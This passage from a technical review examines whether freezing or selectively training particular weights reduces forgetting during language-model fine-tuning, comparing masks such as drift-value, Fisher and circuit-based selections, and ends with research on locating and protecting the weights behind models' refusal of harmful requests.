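Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding, $A_k$ and $M_k$ are what attention and MLP layer $k$ added to the stream, $g$ is a list of scaling factors, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $s_t$ normalises the result. Freezing $w$ leaves all the other terms free to change. There is also no separate connection from the trainable layers to cut, because each entry of $w$ multiplies one coordinate of the whole sum, so setting an entry to zero would block the frozen layers' contributions to that coordinate as well.

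Normalisation can also change a frozen neuron's input. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, (3, 4), and a frozen neuron reads only the first. Dividing by the root mean square, 3.54, gives the neuron an input of 0.85. If training raises the second coordinate to 12, the root mean square becomes 8.75 and the input falls to 0.34, even though the first coordinate is still 3. This effect was small when Aguilar broke down the input drift of frozen neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, with normalisation accounting for less than 1% of it.

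Attention accounted for 49% and trainable MLP neurons for 27%. The remaining 24% came from frozen neurons, which passed different outputs to the next layers because their own inputs had changed. Aguilar calculated that freezing attention should remove 43% of the squared drift if nothing else changed in response. In training runs, freezing attention did better, reducing the loss of old abilities by 57% or 68%, depending on the number format.

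With 40% of the MLP neurons frozen, retention was about the same whether the neurons were chosen by removal-value, by DEFT or at random. At one learning rate, the scores were 0.448, 0.464 and 0.442 respectively, compared with 0.405 when nothing was frozen. Removal-value beat random selection in some other runs, which froze 30% and 70% of the neurons and used a different number format. Capacity measures only how much a neuron contributes, so choosing neurons by what they do might work better, but fine-tuning could still change the model's behavior through the weights left unfrozen.

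### Freezing the weights that would cause the most disturbance

The inputs to frozen weights will still change during fine-tuning, so another option is to freeze the weights whose movement would change those inputs most. Aguilar's drift-value score selects weights this way and is not designed to find the weights that contain an ability.

In a layer that computes $y = Wx$, changing $W_{ij}$ by $\delta$ changes output $y_i$ by $\delta x_j$, whatever the weight's own size. Let $r_i$ be how strongly a change in $y_i$ carries through the activation function and the next matrix into the residual stream. The average squared disturbance is then proportional to

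$$\pi_{ij} = r_i^2\; \mathbb{E}[x_j^2].$$

A weight with an input of typical size 5 and $r_i = 0.3$ scores $5^2 \times 0.3^2 = 2.25$. A weight with an input of typical size 2 and $r_i = 1$ scores $2^2 \times 1^2 = 4$, so it is frozen first. One forward pass over sample text gives all the averages, without labels or gradients.

The derivation assumes that all updates are equally large and have independent signs, so that their cross terms cancel on average. Real updates break this assumption when weights have similar inputs. For an MLP layer's output matrix, the formula gives every weight in a column the same score, so drift-value freezes whole columns, as Source-Shielded Updates does.

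Aguilar combines the two scores in a policy called Guarded Freezing. If the incoming connections can be cut, the policy selects neurons by removal-value. If they can't, it freezes all attention layers and then the MLP weights with the highest drift-value.

### Comparing the scores directly

Aguilar compared drift-value with other scores in the experiment that taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B over 40 passes through the data. Retention is again the lowest score on three older tests. Acquisition is the share of the new facts for which the model ranks the right answer above nine wrong ones. Each method from the random mask row down also freezes about 35% of the MLP weights. The results are averages over nine runs.

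| What was frozen | Retention | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| (Before fine-tuning) | 0.577 | – |
| Nothing | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and random weights | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and weights chosen by RIA | 0.429 | 0.990 |
| Attention and weights chosen by Wanda | 0.458 | 0.987 |
| Attention and columns chosen by Source-Shielded Updates | 0.487 | 0.988 |
| Attention and weights chosen by drift-value | 0.502 | 0.990 |
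| Attention and weights chosen by Fisher score | 0.511 | 0.989 |

RIA is a pruning score that compares each weight with the others in its row and column. Aguilar counts a difference as resolved only if it exceeds both 0.031 and twice its standard error. By that rule, drift-value beats Wanda, RIA, the random mask and attention freezing alone, but its differences from Source-Shielded Updates and Fisher are unresolved. The comparison with Fisher was also unresolved on five other models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Drift-value's practical advantage over Fisher is that it needs no gradients.

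The possible benefit of any choice of weights depends on how much damage is left to prevent. Across 15 combinations of model, learning rate, number format and share frozen, choosing weights by drift-value instead of at random recovered between 20% and 46% of the loss that remained after freezing attention. A developer might expect to recover about 0.1 if freezing attention leaves a loss of 0.3, but the gain would be hard to detect if the remaining loss is 0.05.

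Aguilar also computed drift-value from random tokens instead of English prompts. The resulting mask retained 0.503, compared with 0.500 for one computed from the prompts. Real text also made little difference in a larger test with Fisher scores, where it gained only 0.01. So these scores seem to find weights that carry a lot of signal whatever the input, and probably not the weights for answering science questions or finishing stories, which the old tests measured.

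### How stable the chosen sets are

Masks from different prompts had a Jaccard overlap of 0.89 for drift-value and 0.69 for Fisher, far above the overlap of about 0.21 expected for two random masks of the size used in the main tests. In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B, Aguilar increased the sample from 8 blocks of text to 512, and the overlap rose from 0.66 to 0.93 for drift-value and from 0.44 to 0.76 for Fisher.

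This extra consistency made almost no difference to forgetting. With the larger samples, retention went from 0.499 to 0.502 for drift-value and from 0.510 to 0.512 for Fisher. Fisher, the less stable score, was at least as good at both sample sizes. A developer who wants protection therefore shouldn't choose a score for its repeatability alone.

Fisher masks also change more than drift-value masks as the model trains. After 40 passes, recomputed drift-value masks still overlapped the originals by about 0.75, compared with about 0.5 for Fisher. This may be why the original Fisher mask fell behind in long runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 0.043 after 160 passes. Recomputing the Fisher mask closed that gap. Recomputing the drift-value mask every 40 passes barely changed its result.

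Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, make a stronger case for updating the set of frozen weights during training. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion weights in stages on mathematics, logic, code and dialogue, freezing the 1% of weights with the highest importance scores. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 55.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 59.2% when the frozen set stayed fixed and 61.8% when it was updated every 500 steps. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other models.

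These gains may have little to do with preserving old abilities. Lin and colleagues score weights by their recent squared gradients on the data the model is currently learning, so the updated mask holds back the weights with the largest recent gradients. That could help simply by damping large changes. Their main comparison doesn't include masking a random 1% of weights, and the tests cover the tasks the models were trained on, not abilities from pretraining.

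### Adding units to a fully frozen model

Choosing which weights to freeze helped most in a vision experiment, but a simpler method did better in the same experiment. Aguilar fine-tuned DINOv3, a transformer trained on images, to recognise objects from 3D point clouds, using a deliberately high learning rate. Before this fine-tuning, its accuracy on images was 0.728.

| Method | Image accuracy | Point-cloud accuracy |
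|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.025 | 0.871 |
| Attention frozen | 0.097 | 0.887 |
| Attention and random 35% of MLP weights frozen | 0.187 | 0.888 |
| Same share, chosen by Wanda | 0.233 | 0.884 |
| Same share, chosen by Source-Shielded Updates | 0.344 | 0.883 |
| Same share, chosen by drift-value | 0.440 | 0.882 |
| All original weights frozen, small adapters added | 0.373 | 0.875 |
| All original weights frozen, new MLP neurons added | 0.725 | 0.868 |

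Drift-value kept more than twice as much as the random mask. But the last method kept nearly everything, without choosing which weights to protect. It widens each MLP layer by 10%, initializes the new neurons so that they don't change the output at first, and trains only those neurons while the original model stays fixed. It scores about one point lower on point clouds and makes the model slightly larger.

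The adapters and the added neurons have the same number of trainable weights, and both methods freeze every original weight inside the transformer. Yet one kept about half the image accuracy and the other kept almost all of it. Accuracy evidently depends more on what the trainable parts add to the residual stream when the model processes an old input than on how much of the original model is frozen. When Aguilar trained the original weights along with the new neurons, image accuracy fell to 0.204, even at a lower learning rate.

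The share of frozen weights is a poor predictor of forgetting in language models too. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on a series of text tasks. Models with 86.5% or 93% of their weights frozen forgot about as much as fully fine-tuned ones. Forgetting dropped sharply only when more than about 95% of the weights were frozen.

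Drift-value's advantage in the vision test also depended on the high learning rate. At about a third of that rate, where freezing attention left a loss of only 0.074, drift-value was no better than a random mask.

### Preserving a mechanism or learning less

A frozen model might keep its old abilities simply because it has learned less, as in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with Wikipedia facts. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on old facts first rose to 93% as the model picked up the question format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it knew them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the new facts out of the data, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the damage came with the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

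Whichever part of the model was frozen, forgetting largely rose with the number of new facts learned. The relationship isn't exact, but the model forgot many old facts only when it also learned many new ones. Training only the attention weights kept most of the old facts but taught the model almost no new ones. Training just one of the four kinds of attention matrix had much the same result, keeping between 90% and 93% of the old facts.

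Results from larger models make it less likely that freezing the MLP layers worked by protecting a store of facts. On two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, freezing the MLP layers and training all of the attention layers no longer prevented forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single kind of attention matrix. They think this is because the attention layers in these models have enough room to learn new facts. If they are right, the models forgot old facts even though every MLP weight stayed the same.

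Attention-only training also worked when Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight model on more realistic data, a set of instructions and answers called Alpaca. A judge model chose the model's answers over reference answers 38.8% of the time before training, 50.5% after full fine-tuning and 47.2% after training only attention. Accuracy on old facts started at about 82% and ended at 79.5% with full fine-tuning and 86.0% with attention only.

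New facts also cause more forgetting the more closely they resemble old ones. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model 10,000 invented places whose names resembled real ones to four degrees. As the similarity between the new names' internal representations and those of real cities rose from 0.45 to 0.71, forgetting rose from 2.1 to 10.3 points. In the middle of the network, the representations of real places moved by about 11% (in cosine distance) when the new names looked real, but by only 5% when they were random identifiers. Later layers therefore received more heavily changed inputs in the case where the model forgot more.

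Keeping weights close to their starting values did little to prevent forgetting. In runs that learned about 95% of the new Wikipedia facts, a uniform penalty on weight changes kept 80.9% of the old facts and LoRA kept 83.4%. EWC's result was similar, while the penalty on changed outputs kept 91%.

Aguilar's comparison helps rule out the possibility that good masks work only by reducing learning. Every policy in the Qwen3-1.7B table learned about 99% of the facts, and the random and drift-value masks froze the same number of weights in each matrix. The difference of 0.076 between these two masks must come from which weights they froze.

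But 99% is close to the maximum, so it can hide differences in how quickly the models learned. One model might learn the facts in 10 passes and drift further from its starting point over the other 30, while a model with a restrictive mask might need all 40. Comparing retention when each model first reaches, say, 90% would separate these cases.

Slower training accounts for much of what freezing achieves. When Aguilar halved the learning rate on Qwen3-1.7B with nothing frozen, retention rose from 0.263 to 0.405 and the model still learned 99% of the facts. Freezing attention as well raised retention to about 0.49, nearly as good as the best masks at the higher rate. In that setup, choosing the MLP weights by drift-value added only 0.028 over a random mask, a difference Aguilar counts as unresolved.

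Even the number format had an effect of this size. Many developers store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Near 0.05, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so an update of 0.0001 is lost to rounding. Aguilar's main tests avoid this with a form of rounding that preserves small updates on average. Ordinary rounding discards these updates, which raised retention with frozen attention from 0.356 to 0.498 at the same acquisition. That gain of 0.14 is almost twice what drift-value added over a random mask in the main test.

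The tests also cover a narrow range of learning. Invented facts are mostly unrelated to one another, whereas a new language or a new way of reasoning might need the weights that a score marks for freezing. There are signs of this in small models. With half of its MLP weights frozen by drift-value, Qwen3-0.6B learned 94.9% of the facts, compared with 98.9% under a random mask, and it retained no more than it did under the random mask. On a 360-million-weight model, drift-value gave no clear benefit even with 35% frozen.

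A more direct test of whether freezing preserves particular mechanisms would check whether the protection is selective. If a score identifies weights by what they do, freezing the weights it chooses using arithmetic problems should preserve arithmetic better than freezing those it chooses using French text, at the same level of new learning. Drift-value would probably show little difference, since random tokens worked as well as English prompts.

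## Has knowing where a capability sits improved fine-tuning?

Researchers first tested whether knowing a location helps by editing single facts. They used causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activation at one layer and measured how far the answer recovered. Tracing often pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model, and editing methods changed the weights there. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing gave no insight into which MLP layer was best for replacing a stored fact with a new one. In one variant of the task, tracing results did relate to how well an edit worked, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

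Tracing and editing test different properties of a layer. Tracing restores a layer's activation to test whether the original model passes information about the fact through that layer. Editing succeeds if the layer's new weights override the old answer, which may be possible even if the layer never stored the fact.

Researchers have since used this kind of map in fine-tuning, locating whole tasks instead of single facts. The clearest gains are in learning the new task. Only one of these experiments compares how well the model keeps its old abilities when the weights are selected by location and when the same number are selected at random. In that experiment, most of the benefit came from training fewer weights.

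Training rules use knowledge of where a capability sits in two opposite ways. Some find the weights that an old ability depends on and keep them fixed, because changing them should do the most harm. Others find the weights that the new task depends on and train only those, because changing other weights should do harm for little benefit. The two rules conflict when the old ability and the new task depend on the same weights.

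### Training a circuit or leaving it alone

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (*Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, 2026) studied a case where the rules do conflict. They taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to classify sentiment in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau, using 25 to 100 examples per language. The model could already do this task in Indonesian, so they looked for the attention heads it used for Indonesian.

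The method averages each attention head's output over examples with equal numbers of each label, then calculates how the head's output on a particular text deviates from that average. It traces the deviation through later layers and scores the head by how much the deviation raises the correct label relative to the others. After pruning, the circuit had about 63 of the model's 512 heads. Replacing their outputs with averages cut Indonesian accuracy by 53%, while doing the same to an equal number of random heads outside the circuit cut it by 14%.

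They then trained only the circuit's heads and the normalisation layers, about 2.4% of the weights. As a control, they trained the random heads instead. This control keeps the circuit's heads frozen, so it also tests the opposite rule. The table shows accuracy averaged over languages, training sizes and four random seeds.

| What was trained | New languages | Indonesian sentiment | Indonesian emotions | Indonesian topics |
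|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
| All weights | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| LoRA | 50.3 | 73.0 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| Circuit heads | 54.4 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |

Full fine-tuning nearly destroyed the model's ability to classify emotions. Training only random heads reduced that loss by 30 points, and training only the circuit reduced it by another four. On Indonesian sentiment, the task the circuit was supposed to perform, training the random heads worked slightly better than training the circuit.

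The topic scores are hard to interpret as a measure of retention, because they rose 18 points above their starting value when the circuit was trained. The sentiment examples contained no topic labels, so the model probably got better at answering with a single label. LoRA's 48.5 is the closest of these scores to the original model's, although Nur'aini and colleagues count it as weak retention. LoRA had learned almost nothing about the new languages, so its good retention elsewhere means little.

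A 3-billion-weight Llama gave much the same result. The circuit's heads and the random heads both reached 58.7% on the new languages and about 77% on Indonesian sentiment. The circuit was ahead by three points on emotions, and the random heads were ahead by two on topics. In another test, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged whether one sentence follows from another in several languages. Sets of heads outside the circuit averaged about one point better than the circuit on both the new languages and English.

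Nur'aini and colleagues conclude that circuit training offers the best overall balance, though they accept that other sparse updates can match its accuracy. They also argue that their random control isn't a selection method in its own right, since one has to find the circuit before drawing heads from outside it. But in practice, a developer who had never looked for a circuit could train nearly the same kind of set by picking 63 of all 512 heads at random, because only about eight would come from the circuit.

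### Finding where the new task will be learned

Knowing where a capability sits seems to help more when the aim is to learn a task that the model does badly. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared their arithmetic circuits before and after fine-tuning, picked the five layers where edges had changed most, and restarted fine-tuning with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. This method, CircuitLoRA, gives the chosen layers more capacity to change but still trains all the others.

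The reported average gain over standard LoRA was 2.46%, with a similar number of trainable weights. With rank 32 in the chosen layers and 8 elsewhere, average accuracy on the five kinds of arithmetic was 92.6%. Giving the higher rank to five random layers produced 88.6%, and a uniform rank of 16 produced 89.2%. Since the random version trained the same number of weights, the four-point advantage over it must come from the choice of layers. That advantage shrank to two points at higher ranks. At the lower ranks, about half of the gain over uniform LoRA came from one task, continuing number sequences.

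CircuitLoRA needs the circuit from a model that has already learned the task, so a developer has to fine-tune once to find the layers and again to use them. After the first run, there are simpler ways to choose what to train. Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, also fine-tuned twice, but they selected the weights that had changed most in the first run and trained only those in the second. They found that this sparsity was crucial for preventing overfitting, as well as interference when they combined separately trained updates. The CircuitLoRA experiments don't include a baseline of this kind, such as training the five layers whose weights changed most.

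Wang, Hu and colleagues found a partial way to avoid the first run. For problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, they chose layers by merging the circuits for addition and subtraction with those for multiplication and division. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 67.2% using the circuit for the combined task and 62.3% using random layers. A developer with a library of circuits for simple skills might use them to choose layers for a new combination of those skills.

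Chen, Zhu and Wang try to predict the later circuit instead. They fine-tune for one pass on 1% of the data at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This moves the weights slightly, by $\Delta\theta$. They assume that full training would go about $K$ times as far in the same direction, and estimate a weight's final effect on the task as

$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{before}} + \tfrac12\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta,$$

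where $S$ is the gradient of that effect with respect to all the model's weights. Suppose a weight's effect is 1 now and grows by 0.02 per trial-sized step at the start and by 0.04 at the far end. With $K = 50$, the prediction is $1 + \tfrac12(0.02 + 0.04)\times 50 = 2.5$. Nobody knows in advance how far training will go, so they average the prediction over ten values of $K$.

They then trained the 20% of Mistral-7B's weights with the largest predicted effects and froze the rest. Their comparison separates the benefit of training fewer weights from the benefit of choosing which ones to train.

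| Weights trained | Logic, accuracy | Arithmetic, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random 20% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Top 20% in the original model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Top 20% after the trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Top 20% by prediction | 98.5% | 98.8% |

On logic, a map of the original model was no better than a random choice. On arithmetic, it added 12 points, and mapping the model after the brief trial run added another 31. The trial run provides information about the new task's gradients, so a plain gradient score might capture much of this benefit. Chen, Zhu and Wang tested two gradient-based methods, which reached 24% and 66% on arithmetic.

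Training every weight gave only 15.7%, which is odd because Wang, Hu and colleagues' full fine-tuning reached 79% on addition and subtraction and 96% on multiplication and division, with a model a fifth of the size. Chen, Zhu and Wang used the same learning rate and three passes through the data for every method, which may not suit full fine-tuning. With LoRA the differences were smaller. Every way of assigning ranks scored above 99% on logic, while on arithmetic a random assignment reached 76.4% and the predicted one reached 100%. The results on language understanding are harder to use, because the weight-level method scores 86.3% in the main comparison but 96.3% in the ablation.

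There is less evidence on whether the model keeps its old abilities. After arithmetic training with predicted weights, it averaged 60.1 on a set of general tests, compared with 59.7 with CircuitLoRA and 44.3 and 51.2 with the two gradient-based methods. But the comparison didn't include random weights, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the prediction.

Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether a circuit found before training helps when training has several objectives, with mixed results. They trained only 800 components of Mistral-7B, chosen either from a circuit or at random. Both restrictions worked better than unrestricted training, but the circuit performed virtually the same as the random set, and accuracy on the target task never rose above its starting level. They suggest that training fewer weights simply made the optimisation easier. Larger circuits did beat random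 sets, perhaps because they included more of the components the task would later need.

### Protecting what earlier tasks use

A map made before fine-tuning is a more reasonable guide to abilities the model already has. A neuron's importance for general text can stay fairly stable during fine-tuning. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports median correlations of 0.97 and 0.85 between neuron-importance rankings before and after SFT in two models.

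Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, use such a map to slow down changes instead of forbidding them. Their scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a prediction back to the inputs that produced it. It starts with the score of the predicted token and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it in proportion to their contributions. Liu and colleagues extend this to weights by splitting the credit for each product equally between the input and the weight. For example, if an output of 10 comes from 2 × 3 + 1 × 4, where 3 and 4 are the weights, and has a relevance of 10, the weights receive 3 and 2. For a layer with inputs $P$ and outputs $C$, the scores are

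$$R(W) = \tfrac12\, W \odot \left[P^\top\, \frac{R(C)}{C}\right],$$

where the division is entry by entry.

These scores resemble ordinary importance scores. In a network of purely linear layers, $R(C)/C$ is the gradient of the prediction up to a constant factor for each layer, so the score is the weight times its gradient, up to that factor. The match is looser in a transformer because it isn't linear.

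Liu and colleagues train a separate model on each task, score each model's weights using examples that model answers correctly, and rescale the scores to at most 1. They then train a new model on the tasks in sequence, multiplying each weight's gradient by $1 - \bar R$, where $\bar R$ is the weight's highest score on any earlier task, or zero if that score is negative. A weight with $\bar R = 0.8$ keeps a fifth of its gradient. With Adam, as with projection, the developer should apply the factor to the final update rather than to the gradient.

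After Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned seven tasks in turn with LoRA, its average score was 42.0 with this method and 36.5 without any protection. Both versions scored just under 40 on the last task, so they learned it about equally well. Most of the gain came from the first two tasks, where the model scored 57.7 and 50.5 with protection and 43.2 and 33.5 without it. The method improved retention, but Liu and colleagues don't test whether the improvement depends on which weights it protects. Shuffling the factors among the weights would test this while keeping the overall amount of damping the same.

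The comparison with EWC doesn't settle the question either. EWC averaged 22.7 and scored zero on the last task, which the model had only just been trained on. Liu and colleagues attribute this to poor Fisher estimates, but too strong a penalty would also stop the model from learning. Mixing in old data, which usually helps, did worse than no protection, so the baselines may have been poorly tuned. All the scores are for tasks whose examples helped choose the weights, so they don't show whether the method protects anything else.

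### Training the weights that seem to matter least

In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2025) freeze almost all of the model's weights to protect abilities acquired in pretraining. They train only rows of the MLP output matrices that contribute little to the model's answers on MMLU. To score a row, they scale its output from zero to its actual value in seven steps and average the gradient of the answer's score. They repeat this for 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, then select the rows that most often rank lowest within their layer, taking the same number from every layer.

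This takes nearly eight hours on one consumer graphics card, at 9.69 seconds per question, but a developer needs to do it only once per model. The choice is also fairly repeatable. Wang, Ping and colleagues report that 97.6% of the selected rows stayed the same when they replaced the original sample with all of MMLU, although the full set includes that sample.

LoKI calls each row of the matrix a "knowledge vector", following research that treats MLP layers as a memory. But in that research, the stored item is the vector one neuron adds to the residual stream, which is a column of the matrix. A row combines all the neurons in the layer to compute one coordinate of the layer's output. So LoKI selects output coordinates, not neurons that are free of knowledge. Training 10% of the rows changes only what each MLP layer writes to 10% of the stream's coordinates, and that restriction could reduce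 forgetting whichever rows are chosen.

The results are good. Wang, Ping and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to call software functions and tested it on six other benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics, common sense, code and instruction following. DoRA and PiSSA are variants of LoRA.

| Method | Weights trained | Function-calling accuracy | Average loss on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
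| LoRA | 42 million | 58.3% | 16.1% |
| DoRA | 43 million | 58.9% | 4.9% |
| PiSSA | 42 million | 54.0% | 48.9% |
| LoKI, 10% of rows | 188 million | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 563 million | 58.9% | 1.2% |

LoKI with 30% of rows learned the new task as well as DoRA and lost about a quarter as much performance on other tasks. It trained 13 times as many weights, so having fewer trainable weights can't explain its advantage. The advantage might come from training only the MLP output matrices, because the LoRA model in the table trained every kind of module. A fair control would train randomly chosen rows of the same matrices.

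An average loss can also hide damage. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained to rank search results using LoKI with 30% of rows, lost only 0.5% on average. Its score on trivia questions fell 18%, from 24.4 to 20.1, but a large gain on one common-sense test offset this in the average. The fully fine-tuned model lost 84% on average, partly because it scored exactly zero on three tests. Two of these are multiple-choice, so it had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

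Wang, Ping and colleagues checked the scores by setting 1% of the rows in the 8-billion-weight model to zero. Removing the highest-scoring rows cut average performance by 36.7%, while removing the lowest-scoring rows cut it by 11.4%, so the scores do carry information about importance. But the lowest-scoring rows also mattered, since removing them cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 84.5% to 57.9%. On trivia, the test closest to stored knowledge, it made almost no difference which set they removed. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.3% without the highest-scoring rows and to 62.1% without the lowest-scoring ones.

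Spreading the trainable rows evenly across layers seems to have mattered more than the scores. On the search-ranking task with 10% of rows trained, choosing the lowest-scoring rows in the whole model instead of the highest-scoring ones reduced the average loss from 39.0% to 30.5%. Taking the lowest-scoring rows equally from every layer reduced it further, to 8.9%. Balancing rows across layers doesn't require interpretability, and choosing them at random within each layer might keep most of the benefit.

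### How much of the gain comes from the map?

The table lists the controls in each experiment. "Outside tests" are tests of old abilities that played no part in choosing the weights.

| Method | Located weights | Random set of equal size | Fisher, gradient or magnitude baseline | Similar learning of the new task | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLoRA | Trained at higher rank | Yes | No | Not applicable, since it measures only learning | No |
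| Circuit-targeted fine-tuning | Trained | Yes, from outside the circuit | No | Yes, within a point of the random set | Yes |
| Predicted weights | Trained | Yes, but only for the new task | Yes, two gradient methods | No, for most baselines | Yes, but without the random set |
| Relevance-based gradient scaling | Changed more slowly | No | EWC, which failed to learn | Yes, compared with no protection | No |
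| LoKI | Frozen | No | No | Yes, compared with DoRA | Yes |

Two of the experiments show roughly how much of the gain came from the choice of weights. In the arithmetic test on Mistral-7B, accuracy was 83 points higher with the predicted weights than with full fine-tuning. A random 20% of weights accounted for 28 of those points, and the choice of weights accounted for the other 55. In the test on emotions, by contrast, training random heads gave most of the protection. CircuitLoRA's result is closer to the arithmetic one, since extra capacity helped the model learn only when it was given to the located layers rather than random ones.

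A plausible reason for the difference is that a new task needs particular changes, so a model with a limited training budget learns faster if the weights that can produce those changes are free to move. An old ability can survive in many ways, as long as training doesn't overly disturb the signals it relies on, and almost any tight restriction on training reduces that disturbance. The circuit's four-point advantage on emotions may still be real, and the larger model showed a similar advantage of three points.

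For protection, the most important comparison is with masks from importance scores that take little compute, since some of these beat random masks in Aguilar's experiments. None of the main comparisons here includes a mask from Wanda, Fisher or drift-value scores, so we don't yet know whether a circuit would protect old abilities better than a score computed in one pass through some sample text.

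## Can the weights behind safe behaviour be isolated and protected?

Researchers have tried harder to locate and protect safe behaviour than any other ability. After pretraining, developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo some of this training even when the new data is harmless. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of a set of harmful requests before it was fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and with 41% of them afterwards.

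Safe behaviour ought to be easier to locate than most abilities. Developers add it late in training, so researchers can often compare a model that has it with an earlier version that doesn't, which they usually can't do for grammar or arithmetic.

### Safety neurons and safety layers

Zhao and colleagues use "neuron" for any single row or column of a weight matrix, so their neurons include parts of attention layers. They score each neuron by estimating how much it contributes to its layer's computation on a harmful request, which requires no example answers. They call it a safety neuron if its score exceeds a threshold on every harmful request in a sample.

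The safety neurons made up less than 1% of the weights, and in Llama-2-7B-Chat 77% of them were in attention layers. Ablating them affected safety far more than ablating a random set of equal size, and had little effect on general knowledge or mathematics.

The selection rule doesn't compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so a neuron that is important for processing any text could also qualify. Zhao and colleagues ran the same method on Wikipedia text to find these general-purpose neurons, which they call foundation neurons. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning damages safety because it changes neurons that belong to both groups.

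Their remedy changes the model before fine-tuning and freezes no weights during it. SN-Tune trains only the safety neurons, on 50 examples of refusals. RSN-Tune does the same but leaves out the foundation neurons, so that refusals rely more on weights that later training is less likely to change. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Model | Preparation | Harmful requests answered | Maths accuracy |
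|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | (Before fine-tuning) | 0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 41% | 26.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SN-Tune | 38% | 27.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | RSN-Tune | 26% | 26.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | (Before fine-tuning) | 36% | 43.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 79% | 63.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SN-Tune | 72% | 61.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | RSN-Tune | 41% | 63.2% |

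RSN-Tune kept both models safer with almost no loss in mathematics performance, but it didn't fully preserve their safety. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how few safety neurons lie outside the foundation set. Extra safety training alone wasn't enough. SN-Tune cut Mistral's score from 36% to zero before the mathematics training, but the score still rose to 72% afterwards. The comparison lacks a control that trains random neurons outside the foundation set, which would show whether RSN-Tune works because it trains safety neurons or only because it avoids foundation neurons.

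The neurons identified as safety neurons also depend on the language used in the search. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the search in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, the safety neurons for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. A developer who protected only the English set would leave most of the Thai set unprotected. Similarly, a circuit found using one sentence pattern can miss components that the model uses for another.

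Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, study how the vectors entering each layer vary, and identify a small band of consecutive middle layers that is crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. They freeze this band during fine-tuning. This is easy to do, but changes to earlier layers can still alter the band's inputs, and freezing the band also fixes whatever else those layers do.

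### Disagreement about the location

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (*Localizing Safety Alignment*, 2026) tried to locate safe behaviour in the weights by copying parts of a safety-trained model into an unsafe model of the same architecture. They did this for two pairs of models and tested the hybrids on up to 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used only prompts that the safe model refused and the unsafe one answered.

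In the pair based on Qwen, copying all the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on the three benchmarks, while copying all the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. In the Llama pair, the MLP weights produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals, and the attention weights 5, 0 and 0. Zong and colleagues then split the MLP layers into blocks of four and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that raised refusals most. The block covering layers 8 to 11 was chosen first in all six searches.

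This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found most safety neurons in attention, but neither comparison between attention and MLP layers is quite fair. The MLP layers in these models have roughly four to seven times as many weights as the attention layers, so copying them transfers much more of the safe model. Copying a random subset of MLP weights, equal in number to the attention weights, would be a fairer comparison. Zhao and colleagues' fast method scores MLP neurons by the change in the layer's output and attention neurons by the change in the attention pattern, so the 77% figure depends partly on how the scales of these two measures compare.

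The transplants also suggest that safety doesn't divide neatly into parts. In five of the six searches, adding another block from the safe model sometimes reduced the number of refusals. Fine-tuning with some layers frozen also produces a mix of original and changed layers, so freezing more layers may not always make the result safer.

### Neurons shared with helpfulness

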